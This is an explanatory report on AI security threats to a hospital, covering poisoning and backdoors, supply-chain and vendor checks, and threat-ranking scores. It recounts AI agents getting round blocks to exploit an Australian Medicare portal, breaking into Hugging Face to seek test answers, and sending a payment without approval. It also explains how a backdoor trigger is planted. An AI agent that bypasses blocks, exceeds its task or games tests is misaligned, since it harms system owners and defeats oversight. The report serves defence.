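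Unprompted errors include hallucinations, in which a model states something false or invented. The report that Morton describes treats these as a separate problem from attacks, although both can lead to the same wrong diagnosis or treatment. Errors can also be actions, as when an autonomous agent that managed cryptocurrency sent a significant sum to a stranger after reading a social media post asking for help with a family medical bill. AuntMinnieEurope, which recounts the case, calls it a runtime error, not a cyberattack. The agent's permissions also contributed, because it could make a large payment without anyone's approval.

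One product can have several of these problems. Assessors found more than 500 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Kelly says the agent would also give a credit card number to anyone who claimed to be its master. Repairing all the vulnerabilities might not stop it from doing so.

### The OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public government website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to the published accounts, nobody had asked it to. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September gave the first official account. The agent, an internal OpenAI model, was researching public spending on medicines when it was repeatedly blocked. It found a way around the blocks and into the site, where it opened public and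 non-public files and wrote files to the server.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI told the government by email that the agent had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. The prime minister said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, and that there was no evidence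 of a wider compromise of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing.

Some people doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the website's own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, and suggested that the files written to the server might have been the chart images that the portal routinely created. Neither side had released the agent's logs.

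OpenAI's email became public after that article. It fits the point about the login but not the innocent explanation, because viewing charts doesn't make a server run instructions or create a test file. The agency that runs the portal had also confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) then acknowledged that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. The evidence therefore points to two causes, an agent that went beyond its task and an ordinary flaw in the portal.

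This was probably not an isolated incident. Martin reports that the research lab Transluce linked the same groups of agents to SQL injection and similar techniques against three other organisations' systems in May and June. The agents were doing routine data retrieval unrelated to security. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expects more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

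The same could happen to the example hospital even if it uses no agents itself. Somebody else's agent might visit its website to collect waiting-time statistics and, if the page has a flaw, exploit it simply to finish the task. The hospital's list of attackers doesn't include visitors without a hostile motive. Adding them takes little extra work, because the defences that protect the page against a ransomware gang also protect it against a persistent agent.

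Handling the report afterwards may need more preparation. PM&C found that the government's incident procedures, designed for malicious activity, were not suited to recognising something this new. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security reports from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The hospital should have such an inbox and make sure that someone reads it every day, including at weekends.

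### Working out what went wrong

Suppose a summary at the example hospital omits a patient's blood thinner. To find out why, the security team needs the exact text sent to the model, because the record may have changed since. The team first checks whether that text included the note listing the drug. If it didn't, the likely cause is a fault in the software that gathers the notes.

If the note was there, the team runs the request 20 times with the original text and 20 times without the outside letters and messages. It repeats each version because a language model can give different answers to the same text. If the omission mostly disappears in the second set, someone should read the raw text of the outside documents, including anything invisible on the page. If the omission continues at about the same rate, an ordinary model error is more likely. The comparison isn't conclusive, because removing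 the documents also shortens the record, and the model may summarise a shorter record better.

An agent requires a record of its actions as well as its text. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), recommends logging what agents do and what results, and having a way to interrupt them. At the example hospital, the assistant's vendor holds the text sent to the model, so the hospital has to agree with the vendor in advance on how long to keep it. A month would probably give a doctor time to report a bad summary. Keeping the text for years would make old mistakes easier to investigate, but an intruder at the vendor could then steal more patients' notes.

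## Checking training data, downloaded models and vendors

The example hospital trained neither of its models, so it relies on other companies to protect the training data and the model files. Someone who tampers with either before the product reaches the hospital can change the model's results. The hospital can't inspect most of these companies' work, but it can ask for evidence, test the products it receives and put conditions in the contract.

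### How poisoning leaves a backdoor

An attacker can poison training data just to make a model worse, but the developer will probably notice the drop in accuracy before selling it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally unless an input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, that makes it give the result the attacker wants.

Suppose the triage supplier pays another company to label its training films. An employee there adds a small mark to 250 films of collapsed lungs and labels them normal. The model learns that the mark means "normal". It still flags collapsed lungs on unmarked films, but gives a low score to any film with the mark.

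The employee has to get the altered films past the supplier's checks, but doesn't need access to the model or the training code. To harm a patient at the example hospital, someone also has to put the mark on that patient's film, which requires the same control over inputs as an evasion attack. An attacker can skip this step by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the make of X-ray machine or a trait shared by one group of patients. The attacker then can't single out one person but may harm the whole group.

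Normal accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because test films rarely contain the trigger. If the supplier tests the model on 2,000 films and none has the mark, the model may score as well as a clean one. Even if ten films had the mark and the model got all ten wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

### How few altered samples may be enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) and concluded that 100 to 500 altered samples can be enough to poison a model, however large its training set. The table gives some of the ranges they report. The success rate is how often an input containing the trigger produces the attacker's intended result.

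| Type of model | Altered samples | Training data | Success rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, the usual design for imaging | 100–500 | 10,000 to 1 million images | 70–95% | General image collections and some medical ones |
| Vision transformer, a newer imaging design | 200–400 | 100,000 to 1 million images | 65–85% | General image collections |
| Language model trained to follow instructions | 250–500 | 1 million to 100 million tokens | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
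| Language model trained on people's ratings | 100–250 | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 60–75% | Artificial ratings |

Five hundred images are 5% of a set of 10,000 but only 0.05% of a million. The larger set may still give little protection, plausibly because clean films don't contain the mark, so the model can't learn from them that a marked film can be abnormal.

This reasoning doesn't work for natural triggers. If a million training films include 5,000 correctly labelled cases of pneumonia in one ethnic group, and an attacker adds 250 such cases falsely labelled normal, the model trains on 20 correct examples for every false one. It will probably still learn to recognise pneumonia in that group. An attacker who wants to avoid altering the patient's film may therefore need to alter far more of the training data.

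The medical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Abtahi and colleagues don't separate the results on medical images from the rest, so they don't report how much data was altered in any single medical experiment or what effect this had. For the claim that researchers have poisoned medical imaging models with few samples, they cite *BadNets*, which tested handwritten digits and traffic signs, and a paper on whether AI can recognise a patient's race from medical images. For their vision transformer figures, they cite a 2018 paper, published two years before that design was introduced, so the numbers must come from elsewhere.

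The general finding is still a good reason to protect training data, because medical models often use the same designs as models for everyday photographs. But a hospital shouldn't treat 70–95% as the success rate of an attack on its X-ray software.

### The eight invented scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues also constructed eight attack scenarios for healthcare systems and rated their confidence in each. They gave none of them a high rating, which they reserved for scenarios directly supported by experiments relevant to healthcare.

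| Target | Invented attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | An insider adds altered films to a PACS that feeds retraining | Medium |
| Clinical language model | An insider submits feedback that favours certain drugs | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | An insider submits fake feedback to favour certain providers | Medium |
| Pathology model trained by many hospitals | One hospital sends in poisoned updates | Medium |
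| Models trained on EHR notes | Recruits give scripted histories at fake appointments | Low |
| Organ allocation | An insider alters past allocation records | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | An insider alters records of past crises | Low |
| Commercial model used by 50 to 200 institutions | An attacker poisons it at the vendor | Medium |

In the fake-appointment scenario, the attacker pays 200 to 500 people a total of $20,000 to $200,000 to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months. That estimate leaves out the cost of their appointments, and any of the recruits could report the scheme. In the pneumonia scenario, the attacker uses 250 to 300 films out of a million to make the model miss disease in one demographic group. Because membership in that group is a natural trigger, correctly labelled films from the same group should counteract the attack.

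The researchers also estimated how long these attacks would go undetected, mostly between six months and several years. The scenarios are useful as a list of places to look, but they aren't evidence of how often poisoning happens.

### Do privacy rules hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. Investigators may need to compare records across patients and hospitals, and the US health privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's GDPR restrict such comparisons. But they accept that both laws permit some analysis for healthcare operations and security, and they describe the difficulties as practical hurdles rather than absolute barriers. They don't compare detection times under stricter and looser rules, so their claim is reasonable but untested.

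One of their own examples shows how useful it could be for a hospital to check the data it already holds. Fifty hospitals each contribute 20,000 samples to a shared training set, and one hospital's contribution includes 250 poisoned samples. These make up 0.025% of the whole set but 1.25% of that hospital's share. A random check of 200 samples from that hospital's share would have about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned sample, compared with 5% for the whole set, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

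Privacy rules matter more when a pattern is visible only in data from several hospitals, but hospitals can often share totals, such as 12 missed cases among 300 patients in one age group, without sharing records. Federated learning makes inspection harder by design. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends the coordinator only changes to the model's parameters, so the coordinator never sees the records.

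### What can go wrong with a downloaded model

Developers often build on models published by others, so a clinical product may contain one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Loading the model's file may run hidden code, as with the pickle files described earlier. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw that let malicious models run code.

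A model can contain a backdoor even if its file format can't run code, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived further training, so a supplier could adapt a poisoned model with clean X-rays and still sell a product with the backdoor.

The publisher may also be an impostor. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified Hugging Face account in a company's name. Employees found the account, assumed it was official and uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and change.

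Each problem needs a different check. The check in the last row uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash.

| Problem | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The file runs code | Use a format that can't call functions, and open the file on an isolated machine | A backdoor in the parameters |
| The model has a backdoor | Compare its results with another model's on the same films | A trigger that none of the films contains |
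| The publisher is fake or compromised | Confirm the account through the company's own website, and compare the file's hash with an earlier record | A file that was already malicious when first published |

### What the Hugging Face intrusion reached

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no evidence that the agent had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data.

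Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing. Hugging Face later found that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to the test, and had read some technical records of search queries (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

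This incident alone therefore gives hospitals no reason to distrust models they had already downloaded. The agent was looking for the answers to its test. An intruder who wanted to harm patients might instead have tried to replace a popular medical model. A supplier that recorded the hash of each download could detect the replacement the next time it fetched the file.

### Why one vendor can expose many hospitals

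Vendors often send updates to all their customers through one system, so an attacker who alters a model there can reach every hospital that installs it.

A single hospital may also see too few errors from a backdoor to notice it. The example hospital takes about 55,000 chest X-rays a year. If a fifth are abnormal and the software misses 7% of those, it already misses about 770 a year. A backdoor that hid disease on one X-ray in 10,000 would add only five or six. Across 100 similar hospitals it would add about 550, and the vendor might find the pattern if it collected and compared their error reports.

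Buying from two vendors reduces this risk only if their products don't depend on the same components or suppliers. Both might use the same pretrained imaging model, or rent a language model from the same company.

### A procedure for checking vendors

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers everything from choosing an AI product to retiring it. A hospital can reduce the council's advice to six steps.

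1. **Inventory.** Start from the hospital's list of AI tools and add the vendor behind each one. Compare the hospital's equipment with the FDA's list of AI devices to find any that are missing. Grade each product by the harm a failure could cause. The council gives AI-driven triage as an example of high impact.
2. **Evidence to request.** Ask where the training data came from, how the vendor tested the model and what its latest penetration test found. Also ask for an AI bill of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) proposes using these lists to show the models, datasets, software and services in a product, though it leaves standardisation to future work.
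3. **Contract terms.** Forbid training on the hospital's data without written consent, and require the vendor's subcontractors to accept the same limits. Include a right to audit. The council's sample contract requires vendors to report critical incidents within two hours and others within 24.
4. **Notice of changes.** Require 30 days' notice of planned updates, a chance to test them first, and a way to return to the previous version. The council suggests 72 hours' notice for security patches. A hospital that uses its right to delay a patch also leaves the flaw open for longer.
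5. **Monitoring.** Track errors, how often clinicians override the product, and results for different groups of patients. Check the security settings after every update, since an update can reset them. Repeat the full assessment each year or when the contract comes up for renewal.
6. **Exit.** Ask for 12 to 18 months' notice before the vendor withdraws the product. When the contract ends, recover the hospital's data, close the vendor's accounts and get written confirmation that it has destroyed its copies, including any model that contains the hospital's data.

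A 400-bed hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all of these recommended terms. The council acknowledges that some vendors insist on one-sided terms or refuse to sign hospitals' data-protection agreements. If a vendor refuses a term, the hospital can record the gap in its threat model and decide whether to accept the risk or buy something else.

### Checking the example hospital's two suppliers

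| Step | Triage supplier | Note assistant's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Main server, old test server, remote connection | Vendor, model company, connection to the EHR |
| Evidence | Who supplied and labelled the films, which pretrained model it used, and the hash of each release | Whether either company trains on notes, and how long each keeps them |
| Contract | A separate account for each repair engineer, and prompt reports of suspected poisoning | No training on notes, with the same rule for the model company |
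| Changes | Each new version goes to the isolated test server first | Notice of any new model, instructions or tools |
| Monitoring | Compare flags with radiologists' reports | Collect doctors' reports of wrong summaries |
| Exit | Wipe both servers and close the remote connection | Delete notes at both companies and cancel the access token |

The hospital tests each new version of the triage model on the same 250 abnormal public films. It compares the results film by film, because totals can hide a change. For example, the old version may flag 230 films and the new one 229, even though the new one misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 11 that the old one missed. A radiologist can then look for something the 12 have in common, such as the type of machine. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the old version.

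Records of each version also help when results get worse. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), written for manufacturers, explains that they help tell whether the cause is corrupted training data, a tampered model, a changed version or ordinary drift. At the example hospital, if missed films increase but the model file's hash hasn't changed, the team can rule out a replaced file and check the threshold, the preprocessing code and the X-ray machines.

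A questionnaire covers only what the vendor knows and is willing to disclose. The triage supplier could honestly answer that it protects its training data, without knowing that someone at its labelling company had altered 250 films. Its answers about the product would probably omit the test server it left at the hospital. The council warns against relying only on standard questionnaires and security certificates, and adds in *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) that vendors do not report AI-specific risks.

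The note assistant's vendor replies that it doesn't train on customers' notes, but it can't say how long the model company keeps them. The hospital can't verify from outside that the vendor doesn't train on notes. A contract clause would give the hospital a remedy for a violation but wouldn't reveal one. The hospital records "no training on notes" as an assumption, to recheck if the vendor changes its terms or its model company. It records the model company's storage of notes as an open risk until the vendor finds out how long they are kept.

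## Ranking the threats

The example hospital's list of threats now runs from ransomware and flawed software libraries to hidden text in referral letters. Its security team can't deal with everything this year, so it has to rank them. To do that, it must estimate how much harm each is likely to do and how uncertain that estimate is. Published scores for software vulnerabilities help with part of this, but they don't measure harm to patients, and most attacks on models have no such score.

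### Estimating harm per year

The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The team can estimate how often attacks are attempted from its own logs and from incidents at similar hospitals. Penetration tests and repeated trials on test systems help estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. Clinicians should estimate the harm, since they know what happens to patients when films go unread.

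Comparing different harms requires a common unit. The example hospital counts one point for each patient who suffers a serious delay or a treatment error, and one point for every 500 patients whose notes are exposed. The figure of 500 is a value judgement, and another hospital might reasonably choose 50 or 5,000.

A range shows how uncertain an estimate is, which a single number does not. Suppose the team is 90% confident in each of three ranges: 3 to 30 ransomware attempts a year, a 0.1% to 1% chance that each attempt succeeds, and 100 to 1,000 points of harm from a successful one. Multiplying the three low figures gives 0.3 points of harm a year, and multiplying the three high ones gives 300. That range is too wide for 90% confidence, because the three true values are unlikely to all be at the low ends of their ranges or all at the high ends.

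A better method starts from the middle of each range. When a range spans a large multiple, the most useful middle is the square root of the low figure times the high one. Here the middles are about 9.5 attempts, 0.32% and 316 points, which multiply to 9.5 points a year. Each range runs from its middle divided by 3.16 to its middle times 3.16. If k₁, k₂ and k₃ are these factors and the errors are independent, the factor K for the result is:

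ln K = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²]

K is 7.3, so the result ranges from 1.3 to 70 points a year. The errors may not be fully independent. For example, a team that has forgotten a server may underestimate both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

### What CVSS and EPSS measure

CVSS, the 0 to 10 severity score, describes what an attacker could do with a flaw and how hard it would be to exploit. CVE-2025-58757, the MONAI flaw in which a specially labelled data entry can run code, scores 8.8 in MITRE's *MONAI's unsafe use of Pickle deserialization may lead to RCE* (2025). An attacker can exploit it over a network, easily and without a login, and could then read, change or block everything the program handles. But somebody else has to act first, for example by processing the attacker's data. Version 3.1 of CVSS turns these facts into two numbers:

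impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The weight for a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability is 0.56, and it applies to all three here. The four weights in the second line stand for network access, low complexity, no login requirement and the need for someone other than the attacker to act. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. If nobody else had to act, the last weight would be 0.85 and the score would be 9.8. No weight depends on whether anyone has tried to exploit the flaw.

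EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a machine-learning model calculates it from about 1,400 daily updated signals from sources such as exploit databases and threat reports. EPSS gave CVE-2025-58757, a flaw with a high severity score, only about a 1% chance of exploitation within 30 days. The GCVE vulnerability database lists 0.83% on 28 April 2026, and CVELogic's *MONAI's unsafe use of Pickle deserialization may lead to RCE* lists 0.69% on 14 May, 1.06% on 25 May and 1.39% on 4 June. An undated figure in vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58757* (2025) is 0.61%.

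Flaws with the same severity score can also differ in how likely they are to be exploited. CVE-2025-58756, the MONAI flaw triggered by a malicious checkpoint, has the same CVSS score as CVE-2025-58757, 8.8. But its EPSS was 2.10% on 25 May, twice that of CVE-2025-58757 on the same day, according to CVELogic's *MONAI's unsafe torch usage may lead to arbitrary code execution*.

Many databases show an EPSS percentile beside the probability, and the two are easy to confuse. The percentile is the share of other vulnerabilities that are less likely to be exploited (GitHub, 2024). Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-58757* lists a probability of 0.008 (0.8%) and a percentile of 74.7%. Someone who mistook the percentile for the probability would overestimate the chance of exploitation by a factor of about 90.

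To get a yearly estimate, the team has to convert the 30-day probability, q. If q stays constant, the chance of exploitation within a year is 1 − (1 − q)^(365/30), which gives 7% to 16% for CVE-2025-58757. This is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw somewhere in the world. The chance that it happens at the example hospital is far smaller.

The dated figures also come from an older version of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version for 15 June 2026 with recalibrated probabilities. The new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514 on the company's measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above others, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.025. The company builds the model, so it has an interest in the result. Its argument against relying on severity alone is still sound, because a rule to fix everything scoring 7 or more on CVSS covers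 over half of all published vulnerabilities.

Neither number measures harm to patients. The GDCM flaw, which lets a malformed film crash the triage software, affects only availability, so the CVSS formula above gives it at most 7.5. The MONAI flaw scores higher, but the GDCM flaw is more urgent at the example hospital because the triage software there never calls MONAI's pickle functions. A hospital can adjust a CVSS score for its own systems, but it then has to judge the harm to patients itself.

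### Known-exploited lists and SSVC

A known-exploited list records vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities added in the first half of 2026 to the list kept by the security company VulnCheck. That is about 1.4% of the number of vulnerabilities published in the same months, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

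The 1.4% is easy to misread because some of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years, and attackers may yet exploit many of the new ones. The share fell from 1.9% even though the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose, mainly because the number published surged. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, a much larger count because it includes old flaws that they keep using.

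The finding shows that a hospital can safely leave many flaws until the next scheduled update, provided it can act fast on the few that matter. In Garrity's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, and attackers had exploited 23% of the listed flaws by the day of publication. Exploit code is a weaker warning. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for more than 10,000 vulnerabilities numbered in 2025, but attackers had exploited only about 1% of all that year's vulnerabilities by the end of 2025. Much of the AI-generated exploit code did not work.

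Lists of exploited flaws also differ. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to see what attackers try. Attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against these computers, but only 12 were on the list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) replaces a single score with a series of questions that lead to a decision. CERT/CC, a US vulnerability research centre, developed it after criticising CVSS in 2018. In the MITRE record for CVE-2025-58757, CISA answers that exploit code exists, that attackers can't automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives total control of the software. In the full method, each organisation also judges the effect on its own work and on people's safety, so a hospital can take the risk to patients into account.

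In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to set patching deadlines in a similar way. The deadlines depend on four conditions: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to the security company Tenable, combining the answers gives 16 tiers. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions. The order doesn't bind hospitals, though CISA "strongly encourages" other organisations to do the same (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). On the hospital's internal triage server, CVE-2025-58757 would meet only the condition about control, so the patch could wait.

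### The case for fixing software first

Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, more than through any other route, according to Tenable (2026). The median time to install a fix had grown from 32 to 43 days. Hospitals' own incident reports also describe many cases of ransomware and stolen records, but no confirmed malicious evasion attack on a clinical model.

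Even attackers who target AI products tend to use ordinary software flaws. Garrity lists 28 exploited vulnerabilities in such products. Attackers used two of them to break into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, where they collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other systems.

Attacking the model is also often unnecessary. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss an attacker who wants a patient to get a false cancer diagnosis. Secretly altering the scan so that a model misreads it takes considerably more effort than altering the medical record. An intruder at the example hospital who can rewrite a radiologist's report doesn't need to mislead the triage model.

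Raff and colleagues also calculate when it is worth replacing a model with a robust one, meaning a model trained to resist altered inputs. Robust models usually make more ordinary mistakes, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by switching, p the share of inputs that are attacks, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack. The calculation assumes that every attack works on the normal model, and that the robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models break even when:

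cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is the harm from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to z = pA. If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The example hospital takes about 55,000 chest X-rays a year. If its model were 95% accurate and attackers altered five films a year, a robust model would be worthwhile only if it made fewer than five extra mistakes. If each attacked film did 100 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the hospital could accept about 470 extra mistakes. The result depends heavily on how many films attackers alter and how much more harm each one does than an ordinary mistake, and nobody knows either number well.

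Raff and colleagues then use their own judgement to rate attacks by how much the attacker knows. If the attacker has limited knowledge, they consider evasion a realistic threat, poisoning an unrealistic one, and model copying and data extraction problems that existing tools can solve. They consider any attack that needs full knowledge of the system impractical. They also reviewed eight supposedly real attacks and found that measures outside machine learning could have largely dealt with most of them. In the Chinese tax fraud, which brought in $77 million, registering people in person and issuing cryptographic keys would have worked better than facial recognition.

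In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) used full access to examine deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They too concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than the faint pixel changes that most research papers study.

### The case for treating attacks on models as urgent

An attacker doesn't have to break in if they can already use a model or supply its inputs, for example through a public symptom checker, a telemedicine photograph or a referral letter. Patching every server in the hospital would not prevent these attacks.

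Attackers can also test a released model in private. Raff and colleagues accept that this changes their advice, and give the example of Cylance, an antivirus product. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found text it associated with safe files, and added that text to malicious files, which the product then let through. Raff and colleagues say a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

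These attacks also tend to be missing from the usual rankings. A hidden sentence in a letter has no CVE number, so it has no CVSS or EPSS score and will never appear on a known-exploited list. A team that sorts its work by those scores in effect treats the sentence as having no risk.

Attacks are also getting cheaper, since AI agents can now do work that used to need a specialist. Raff and colleagues warn that if an organisation improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route left. In 2023 they wanted companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, but thought hospitals were not yet worth the effort for attackers who target models.

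### How the two sides answer each other

People who rank software vulnerabilities first can reply that AI agents make ordinary attacks cheaper too. If both kinds of attack cost a tenth as much, the ordinary one is still the better choice for a criminal. They can also point out that Evtimov and colleagues rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even though they knew every component of the systems they attacked. Repeated attempts may show up in the logs, unless the attacker practises on a downloaded copy. A patient could also lie in a letter instead of hiding an instruction in it.

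Those who rank attacks on models higher can answer that rewriting a report requires permission to edit the EHR, which patients and referring clinics lack, and usually leaves a log entry under a user's name. Altering a film on its way to the triage server may leave no such entry. Hospitals can also patch software flaws in days or weeks, whereas a model's weaknesses can last as long as the product. Evtimov and colleagues doubted that faint pixel changes were important, but they found that simpler attacks were just as hard to defend against, and that ordinary measures such as patching and checking inputs were difficult to apply to models.

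Both sides are right about different systems. The only practical ways to mislead the example hospital's triage model go through its internal network, so ordinary security should come first for that model. The note assistant is designed to accept text from people outside the hospital, so attackers can reach it without breaking in first. Comparing specific attack routes will give the hospital a more useful ranking than deciding whether software or models matter more in general.

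The break-even calculation also supports a narrower conclusion than the title of Raff and colleagues' paper might suggest, because it covers only the cost of a robust model. A hospital that decides against one may still find cheap ways to stop an intruder from altering films.

### Scores for attacks on models

Bitton and colleagues tried to give attacks on models a severity score like CVSS. Eight experts in security and machine learning compared pairs of attributes, such as two kinds of access, and said which was harder for an attacker to obtain and by how much. The researchers turned these answers into weights and asked anyone whose answers were inconsistent to revise them. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

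The highest scores went to evasion using only a model's decisions, evasion prepared on a substitute model, and copying a model through queries. All three need little access. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its possible effects, because the attacker must be able to change the training data.

The scores are the opinions of eight specialists in 2021, who could be wrong even though they strongly agreed. The scores also reflect general priorities. The specialists rated tampering and disclosure as more severe than denial of service, but an outage may do the most harm in a hospital.

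Bitton and colleagues assess a whole system by drawing a graph of the steps an attacker could take and multiplying impact by likelihood. In their demonstration, an attacker can query a public prediction service directly. The attacker can also break into a web server, exploit an SQL injection flaw in the database behind it, and poison the data used to retrain the model every hour.

If an attack route needs two steps, with likelihoods a and b, its combined likelihood is ab. If the attacker can reach a goal in either of two ways, with the same likelihoods, the combined likelihood is a + b − ab. With likelihoods of 0.61 and 0.71, these formulas give 0.43 and 0.89. Both formulas assume that the two likelihoods are independent, which is false if the two ways start with the same stolen password.

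The likelihoods are the weakest part of the method. Bitton and colleagues assign a software flaw 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71 depending on how complex it is to exploit, using values from an old version of CVSS. The MONAI flaw would probably get 0.61 or 0.71, although its EPSS score suggests about a 1% chance of exploitation in a month. A hospital can use the method to see which steps connect, but it shouldn't treat the likelihoods as yearly probabilities.

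### What ECRI's hazard list measures

ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, ranks health technology hazards every year. Its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) puts the misuse of AI chatbots first. Being unprepared for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, comes second, and cybersecurity risks from old medical devices come eighth.

ECRI's staff nominate hazards from incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits and problem reports, and a wider group that includes outside advisers chooses ten. They consider severity, frequency, breadth, publicity and how hard the problem is to notice. Any one of these factors can be enough to include a hazard, but every hazard on the list has to be at least partly preventable. ECRI states that the hazards are not necessarily the most frequent or the most severe, so a hospital can't convert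 a rank into a probability or a number of injured patients.

The top entry concerns wrong answers from chatbots, with no attacker involved. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a test in which a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode used in electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. ECRI tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not products designed for healthcare, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* (2026), so the results are weak evidence about the example hospital's note assistant.

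The list also changes from year to year. Vulnerable technology vendors were third in ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* but have no separate entry in 2026. ECRI warns that a hazard can remain dangerous after leaving the list, and it now includes vendor outages among the causes of digital darkness. Better figures on harm from AI may come later, since ECRI (2026) extended its reporting network to AI errors only in August and called for more data. For now, the list is most useful for finding gaps in a hospital's own register, such as a missing plan for working without computers.

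### A register for the example hospital

The table lists the example hospital team's estimates for six threats. All the numbers are invented to show the method, and another hospital should not copy them. The last column gives points of harm per century because some yearly figures are tiny.

| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance that one succeeds | Points if it does | Points per century: middle (90% range) |
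|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware outage | 3–30 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 | 950 (130–7,000) |
| Breach at the note assistant's vendor | 3–30 | 0.1–1% | 10–100 | 95 (13–700) |
| Exploited library flaw | 0.03–0.3 | 10–100% | 1–10 | 9.5 (1.3–70) |
| Prompt injection | 2–20 | 0.3–3% | 0.3–3 | 5.7 (0.8–42) |
| Image evasion | 0.001–0.1 | 10–100% | 0.1–1 | 0.1 (0.006–1.7) |
| Membership inference | 0.01–1 | 0.01–1% | 0.1–1 | 0.003 (0.0001–0.1) |

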